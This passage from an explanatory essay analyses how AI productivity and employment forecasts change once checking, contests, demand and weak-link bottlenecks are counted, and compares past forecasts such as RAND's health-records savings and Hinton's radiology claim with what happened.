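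Anthropic's estimate needs a larger correction because nobody timed the users. Claude's estimates allow for reading and revising during the conversation, but Anthropic says that it cannot account for what people do afterwards, including checking the work. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, a saving of 80 percent, and the user then spends another 18 minutes checking the result. The saving falls to 60 percent. Anthropic's method adds up the logarithm of each speedup, so the effect on growth is larger than it looks:

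**ln(90 ÷ 18) = 1.61, but ln(90 ÷ 36) = 0.92**

If every task needed this much checking, the estimate would fall from 1.8 percent a year to about 1.0 percent. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic later also arrived at about 1.0 percent, adjusting instead for how reliably Claude completes its tasks.

### Delay, contests and shifted work

In this formula, slow complementary investment delays the gain but does not change its final size. If training and redesign take 20 years instead of ten, and the gain builds up evenly, Acemoglu's 0.66 percent becomes 0.33 percent after ten years and reaches 0.66 percent after 20. Measured productivity may also dip first, as in the J-curve. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) models the delay by combining Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on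 how earlier technologies spread. Anthropic's 1.8 percent a year would be 0.9 percent if universal adoption took 20 years.

So far the gains seem to be coming slowly. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity is small and attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI.

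The date of the productivity gain matters to anyone who has to balance a budget before it arrives. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that the Congressional Budget Office first included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline forecast in February 2026. CSIS estimates that federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over a decade if the recent improvement in productivity turns out to be temporary.

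Contest automation raises costs without adding useful output. Suppose that half a percentage point of Acemoglu's 4.6 percent consists of contested tasks such as billing appeals, and that total spending on them rises by 10 percent instead of falling by 14.4 percent. The TFP gain is then:

**(4.1% × 14.4%) − (0.5% × 10%) ≈ 0.54%**

Nobody has measured how much of the economy consists of contests, so the half point is only an illustration. It shows that contests would have to be common, or grow a great deal, to change a national forecast much. They matter more in a forecast for hospital billing or recruitment.

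Automation also saves less money when it moves work to higher-paid employees. In the earlier clinic example, software replaced 160 hours of transcription a week but added 20 hours of typing for doctors. If transcriptionists cost $25 an hour and doctors $125, the clinic saves $4,000 a week but loses $2,500 in doctors' time. A forecaster who looked only at the transcriptionists would overstate the weekly saving by $2,500, although their estimate of hours saved would be off by only an eighth.

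### Separate corrections for growth and jobs

Rebound hardly changes a growth forecast. When a task becomes 14.4 percent cheaper, most of the gain comes from savings on what people were already buying. The extra units add less because buyers didn't think they were worth the old price. If buyers spend the same total on the affected tasks, they get about 17 percent more of them, and Acemoglu's estimate rises only from 0.66 to about 0.72 percent.

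Rebound can reverse the forecast for employment in a single occupation. If AI saves 27 percent of the labor in everything an occupation does, hours fall by 27 percent when the volume of work stays the same, but rise by 2 percent when volume grows by 40 percent (0.73 × 1.40 ≈ 1.02). Whether demand grows that much depends on its elasticity.

Checking lowers the forecast of growth but raises the forecast of hours, because people do the checking. With a saving of 18 percent, volume must rise by only 22 percent to keep hours constant, compared with 37 percent when the saving is 27 percent.

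The table applies each correction by itself, starting from a TFP gain of 0.66 percent and a 27 percent fall in hours.

| Added work | What to change in the forecast | TFP gain over ten years | Hours in an affected occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own checking | Nothing, if a trial timed it | 0.66% | −27% |
| Checking passed to others | Labor saving, from 27% to 18% | 0.44% | −18%, including the checkers' hours |
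| Slow training and redesign | Date, from 10 years to 20 | 0.33%, reaching 0.66% after 20 years | About −14%, before adding time for training |
| Contest automation | Count the cost but no extra output | 0.54% | Higher on both sides while people handle the cases |
| Work moved to costlier staff | Value the added hours at their wage | Lower, by the cost of those hours | Down for one occupation, up for another |
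| Higher demand | Volume | About 0.72% | +2% if volume rises 40% |

A single discount for "AI hype" does not work because the corrections for checking, contests and demand, applied together, change the growth and job forecasts in different ways. With a labor saving of 18 percent and the same contests, the TFP gain falls by roughly half, to about 0.34 percent, or slightly more with rebound. If volume in the occupation still rises by 40 percent, its hours go up by 15 percent, so a forecast of large job losses becomes a forecast of more work.

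More hours in an occupation may not mean more jobs, and national employment depends on much besides AI. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey in which economists forecast the share of American adults in the labor force in 2050. They expect it to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 55.0 percent if it progresses rapidly. The drop of 3.4 points in the slow scenario is probably due to an aging population, and faster AI progress lowers the forecast by about four more points.

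### Weak links

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings on separate tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that averaging tasks this way can mislead when they form a chain, because the slowest one holds back the rest. Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier argued more generally that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose a home inspector spends three hours at each house and one hour writing the report. Every inspection needs both, and the inspector works 40 hours a week.

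| | Hours at the house | Hours on the report | Inspections per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Report takes half as long | 3 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Report takes a tenth as long | 3 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| Report takes no time | 3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| No time to write, 15 minutes to check | 3 | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| No time for the report, machines do 90% of the visit | 0.3 | 0 | 133 |

Even perfect automation of report writing raises output by only a third. Automating most of the visit, so that it takes 18 minutes instead of three hours, then raises output tenfold. Checking each report for 15 minutes adds little to a three-hour visit, but once visits take 18 minutes, it would cut the weekly number from 133 to 73.

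In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the whole economy using such "weak links". The model's key number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. At zero, tasks can't replace each other at all, as in the inspector's case. At 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited.

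If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, then:

**output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Tasks people do by thinking, such as anything a remote worker does at a computer, might be a third of GDP. Making those infinitely productive would raise GDP by just under a fifth. That gain is very sensitive to σ and would be 50 percent at a σ of 0.5 and more than 200 percent at 0.75.

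The assumption that nothing else changes also matters a lot. The inspector gained from faster reports only by spending the freed hour on more visits. The formula holds the amount of other work constant, as if everyone who used to do cognitive work stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would become 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and GDP would rise by 78 percent. That is surely too high, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. But growth, as well as unemployment, depends on how quickly people can change jobs. Filippucci and colleagues similarly find that weak links between industries matter little when workers and capital can move freely.

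Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce new ideas as well as goods. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040.

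The faster path starts at 4.2 percent growth in 2020. US output per hour has grown about half as fast since 2019, so the economy has so far stayed much closer to the slow path, though a later jump is still possible.

The historical half of the paper supports the view that growth depends on automating new tasks rather than on improving the machines people already use. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 percent of American TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no tasks had been automated after 1950. But they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over, an approach they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what they measured, their estimate of how much faster machines' productivity grew than people's would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to almost zero.

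### When machines do the remaining tasks too

The same model can produce explosive growth. More output pays for more research, which improves machines, which can then take over more tasks and raise output again. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a number, Φ. In terms of data, it is roughly:

**Φ ≈ [growth in people's own productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ growth in output**

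The automation rate is how fast the share of tasks that still need people shrinks. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, each round adds more, and growth keeps accelerating.

Jones and Tonetti assume that people's own productivity grows by 0.5 percent a year and output by 3 percent. The share of tasks that need people has been shrinking by 1.7 percent a year in American business, which makes Φ slightly less than 1. The computer industry's rate of 4 percent makes Φ about 2. The threshold is about 1.75 percent a year, so the economy may already be close to it. The weak links still make the acceleration slow. Even with Φ at 2, income takes about 40 years to become infinite in the model, which in practice means that growth runs into some limit the model leaves out.

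Checking affects Φ through the automation rate. Suppose AI takes over tasks at 4 percent a year, but people still do a fifth of the work in each task by checking the output. The effective rate is then 3.2 percent and Φ falls to about 1.7, so growth still explodes, but later. This assumes that machines eventually take over the checking too. If they never do, the share of work that needs people can't fall to zero, and the long-run result no longer holds.

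Jones and Tonetti also work out the case where people always have to do 5 percent of tasks. Infinite productivity in the other 95 percent then multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. After that, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. On the slow path, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades may not show which one we are in.

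In other models, fast growth comes sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger at Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

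Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, even though they think AI's capabilities are already exploding. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that Jones's argument already allows for very rapid progress in AI.

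*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. The forecasts depend on whether any essential task will keep needing people and, if not, how soon machines will take over the last ones. Jones co-wrote both the model in which growth reaches 2.5 percent in 2075 and the scenario in which it reaches 15 percent in 2030, so the assumed pace of automation can matter more than who makes the forecast.

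Research is an important test because it drives the loop. AI can propose millions of new materials, but as Aghion and Bunel point out, someone still has to make and test them. If robots can run the tests and software can judge the results, this weak link disappears. But better proposals will mostly lengthen the queue for testing if each experiment takes a month in a laboratory with a fixed number of benches.

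Checking may be easier to automate than experiments. At the company He and colleagues studied, software came to review most code changes, and people reviewed a smaller share. But the Swedish screening program kept one radiologist on every mammogram, partly so that someone would be accountable for the result. Liability laws could therefore keep human review as a weak link even after the technology makes it unnecessary. If the law requires three minutes of human review for a task that used to take an hour, each reviewer can complete at most 20 times as many tasks as before, however good the AI becomes.

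## Past forecasts compared with results, and how far the comparison fits AI

The dates for two well-known forecasts about computers in medicine have passed, and both forecasts were wrong, largely because people assumed that whatever the software could do would happen in practice. Recent forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low.

### RAND's $81 billion

In 2005, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that electronic records could eventually save the US more than $81 billion a year. The total combined RAND's estimate of $77 billion in efficiency savings with about $4.5 billion from fewer injuries caused by drugs.

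They took the savings reported in published studies of hospitals and clinics that already had the software, and estimated what similar providers could save. Then they simulated adoption rising to 90 percent over 15 years, starting from 20–25 percent of hospitals and 15–20 percent of doctors' offices.

When a study found no benefit, or a loss, Hillestad and colleagues attributed this to ineffective or unfinished implementation. That choice can greatly affect the estimated savings. Suppose hospitals spend $100 billion a year on some task, and adoption of software for it rises from 20 to 90 percent. Half the studies find that the software saves 10 percent, and half find that it saves nothing. The average of all the studies gives a national saving of $3.5 billion a year ($100 billion × 70% × 5%), while the successes alone give $7 billion.

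Hillestad and colleagues called their results "potential" savings, meaning savings that were possible if providers widely adopted connected systems and used them effectively. They did not consider their estimate especially optimistic. Productivity growth like that in retail, which they attributed to information technology, would have saved $346 billion a year.

| Source of savings | $ billions a year at 90% adoption | Share |
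|---|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | 34.7 | 45% |
| Drugs, laboratory tests and scans | About 23 | 30% |
| Hospital nurses' time | 13.7 | 18% |
| Transcription and handling of charts | 5.6 | 7% |

Critics doubted the forecast immediately. Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* describes companion papers in the same issue of the journal. In one, Clifford Goodman of the Lewin Group, a consultancy, wrote that none of the savings were likely to lower national health spending.

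Dranove and colleagues recount that Jaan Sidorov questioned in 2006 whether software could replace a doctor's whole clerical staff. He may well have been right to, but transcription and charts make up only 7 percent of the projected total, which would still have exceeded $70 billion without them.

Sidorov's other arguments put more of the total in doubt. According to Broder, in *Health Affairs paper*, Sidorov found evidence that electronic records increased billing, made doctors less productive and left the ratio of providers to patients unchanged. MM+M's *When Frist and Clinton agree* adds that he compared two promises made for the software: savings of $13,000 per physician per year, and up to $86,400 in extra revenue per provider over five years, or about $17,000 a year. If both came true, a practice would gain up to about $30,000 a year per physician, but about $17,000 of that would be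 extra payments from patients and insurers.

The projection did include a loss of doctors' time, but only a temporary one. Hillestad and colleagues assumed a practice would lose 15 percent of its productivity for three months. For a doctor who brings in $400,000 a year, that is a one-time loss of $15,000. A permanent loss of 2 percent would cost $8,000 a year, or $120,000 over the 15 years. The eye doctors described earlier were still seeing fewer patients per session several years after their department switched.

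### The reassessment in 2013

In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (2013), two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones, checked whether the conditions in the 2005 forecast had been met. Only 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals used even a basic electronic record. Competing systems were not designed to exchange data. Doctors found the software hard to use, perhaps because they were not the vendors' main customers. Insurers still mostly paid for each service separately, and many vendors designed their products mainly for documentation and billing.

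RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) also notes that annual US health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast. That growth is weak evidence against the forecast, because the model projected savings of $59 billion in the tenth year, about 2 percent of the $2.8 trillion the country was spending by 2013. Savings of that size could easily have occurred while total spending rose.

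Kellermann and Jones blamed slow adoption, poor design and health systems' failure to change how they worked. Slow adoption was a reasonable explanation in 2013, when the share of hospitals using the software was still far below 90 percent. It was less convincing by 2017, when nearly all hospitals had the software and the evidence on costs was still mixed.

They also concluded that the 2005 analysis was sound and that the savings should arrive once its conditions were met. But this again treats every disappointing result as poor implementation, which is the step that raised the original estimate. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely the conditions are. Suppose each of the four (connected systems, wide adoption, effective use and changes in health care) had a 70 percent chance of being met, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all four would be 24 percent. If the savings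 required all four, the expected saving would be about $19 billion a year instead of $81 billion.

At least one condition looked doubtful from the start. Hillestad (2008) testified to the Senate, in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, that hospitals and doctors would pay for the systems while insurers received most of the savings. Shorter stays and fewer tests can also reduce a hospital's income. Hospitals therefore had more reason to use the software for billing than to reduce the amount of care they provided.

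Five companies sponsored the 2005 study: Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox. Cerner sells medical record software, so it stood to gain from a large estimate. An independent committee advised the researchers, who stated their assumptions, and the funding alone doesn't show that anyone altered the result. But the treatment of failed projects favored the sponsors, and counting those failures in full would have made the study more useful to Congress.

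### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an immediate end to radiologist training because he expected software to soon read scans better than radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's online scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), gives the prediction a deadline of 2021 and marks it as missed.

Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, 2026). Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes rapidly growing numbers of scans and a continuing shortage of people to read them. High pay and a shortage are good evidence that demand exceeds supply, but they don't show how many more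 radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI.

Hinton was partly right about the software. The chest X-ray program in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than most of the radiologists. But he was wrong to predict that software that reads images well would make radiologists unnecessary. Hospitals mostly added the software to radiologists' work, and the number of scans grew. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because radiologists have to work out which of the tools' findings are false.

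Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have led to a shortage. If a country with 100 radiologists trained no new ones for ten years while three retired each year, it would have 70 left. If the number of scans grew by 30 percent over the same period, each radiologist would have 86 percent more scans to read, and AI would need to cut the time per scan by 46 percent to keep their hours the same. Training too many radiologists would also waste money, but a country can correct a surplus faster than a shortage because new specialists take years to train.

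The people who operate the scanners are scarce too. According to O'Donnell and Jones, the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect for a labor market of its size. Both run training programs and so have an interest in reporting a shortage, but the figures come from Lightcast, a labor data company. Software that reads images doesn't position patients in the machine, so if faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, technologists will have more work.

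### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

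The errors were not the same for every kind of forecast.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at an annual rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
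| Adoption: share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economy: effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Forecasts were furthest off about AI's capabilities. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These forecasters were still roughly right about the economy.

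A correct forecast of one of these quantities therefore gives limited support to a forecast of another. A model can score very well on a mathematics test of skills that few employers need. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than it saves them. Even if all $100 billion came from American customers, and they saved three dollars for every dollar they spent, their savings before subtracting that spending would be about 1 percent of US output. Adoption figures count a task the same whether AI saves an hour on it or a minute. Customers also use some of the AI they buy in contests such as billing disputes, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

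How accurate past forecasts look also depends on which ones are counted. AI Forecast Ledger tracks only the most prominent predictions, and four of the five it had settled by August 2026 were misses. One miss was the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, but Todd would call it only a little too optimistic. For planning a budget, the delay may matter more than the direction of the error.

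### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers, also measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. In January, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours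 by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

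Progress has been weaker on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary work may be harder still, because instructions are incomplete and files are out of date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's results. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an estimate of eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of real work.

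An AI's time horizon also doesn't measure how much time it saves. Suppose AI attempts a task that takes a person 27 hours, someone spends three hours checking the result, and the person does the whole task by hand if the AI has failed. The task then takes three hours of human work if the AI succeeds and 30 if it fails.

| AI's success rate | Hours checking | Average hours redoing the task | Total | Time saved |
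|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 39% |
| 80% | 3 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 69% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 88% |

Better AI saves much more time here, but checking grows from less than a fifth of the remaining work to nearly all of it.

### The argument from past technology to AI

These records can support an argument that AI will save less labor, or save it later, than its abilities suggest. The argument has four premises:

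1. Software that sped up a task has often left its users with as much work as before, and has saved less money than forecasters expected.
2. The main causes lay in workplaces, markets and laws, so they were not peculiar to the software of the time.
3. AI is entering similar workplaces, markets and laws.
4. AI will not remove those causes within the period of the forecast.

If all four are true, a forecast that counts only the time saved on tasks will be too high or too early.

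The evidence for the first premise is good, but it doesn't justify changing "often" to "always". Electric motors eventually transformed factories, and AI cut the number of mammogram readings in Sweden almost in half. Medical records may be an unusually bad case, chosen for study partly because so many doctors complained about them.

Medical records also raise a problem for the second premise. American hospitals bought them with some $20 billion in federal subsidies and used them to meet insurers' billing rules. Doctors cannot go back to paper, whereas a programmer who pays for an AI tool can cancel it if it wastes time. Some of the added work was therefore peculiar to American health care, but probably most of it was not, since in the comparison with other countries the American setting accounts for at most about a third of the time American clinicians spend in the record. Employers can also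 impose AI, as did the company that told its engineers to double their output.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. A hospital that adopts AI still has the same insurers, malpractice law and patients. Regulators want evidence before they let software act alone, and collecting it is slow. The Swedish screening trial, for example, began enrolling women in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. Some work is physical, such as moving patients or testing new materials. Rivals will also respond by adopting AI.

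Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Medical record software improved slowly, and the time doctors spent using it was still rising years after installation, whereas AI models change within months. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a trial published two years after it starts will have tested models with about a hundredth of the horizon of the newest ones. AI can also do some of the checking, as it now does for most code changes at the company He and colleagues studied. It could also help redesign the work around AI.

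The best evidence that AI can get past such obstacles comes from AI research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

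Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the strongest claims economists have made about bottlenecks are wrong, because extra research labor doubled the speed of progress without the supply of computing holding it back. Computing could still become a limit later, but the result is evidence against a general rule that faster thinking immediately hits a bottleneck. However, an AI company is an unusually favorable workplace. It can test much of its work by computer and reorganize its research without asking an insurer or a court, advantages that a hospital mostly lacks.

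Comparing AI with older technology is therefore a poor way to predict what AI will be able to do, and AI's own recent record is a much better guide. The comparison is more useful for predicting hours, costs and national productivity, which depend more on institutions. Even for these, it is stronger evidence that AI's economic effects will be delayed than that they will be permanently limited.

### Which kinds of added work shrink as AI improves

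| Source of added work | As AI improves | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Shrinks | New uses at the edge of what AI can do |
| Checking | Shrinks where a computer can test the result | Liability, and results that only judgment can assess |
| Work moved to skilled staff | Shrinks if AI does the clerical step itself | Seniors who take over juniors' tasks |
| Hard cases and monitoring | Fewer cases remain, but they are harder | Loss of practice |
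| Learning and redesign | Could shrink or grow | Tools that keep changing |
| Higher demand | Can grow until buyers have enough | People still do part of each unit |
| Higher standards | Does not shrink by itself | Employers, customers and regulators |
| Contests | Does not shrink by itself | Both sides have better AI |

Errors in clinical notes and code should become rarer, so the time spent correcting them is the safest item to reduce in a long-term forecast. Doctors will still have to check notes wherever a law or an insurer requires their signature, however accurate the model is.

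Partial automation can also leave fewer people who are good at checking the machine's work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to recognize the machine's mistakes. O'Donnell and Jones worry that AI may absorb the routine work that beginners used to learn from. A hospital that gives all the easy scans to software may then have to pay for practice that trainees once got on the job. This problem disappears only if AI becomes good enough, and the law permissive enough, that nobody has to take over from it.

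Better technology alone is least likely to reduce the workload from contests. If AI cuts the time a person spends on each insurance appeal by 90 percent but the number of appeals grows tenfold, the total hours stay the same. Clinics and insurers could let their software settle the cases without people, but a clinic that loses money this way would have good reason to ask for a human reviewer again.
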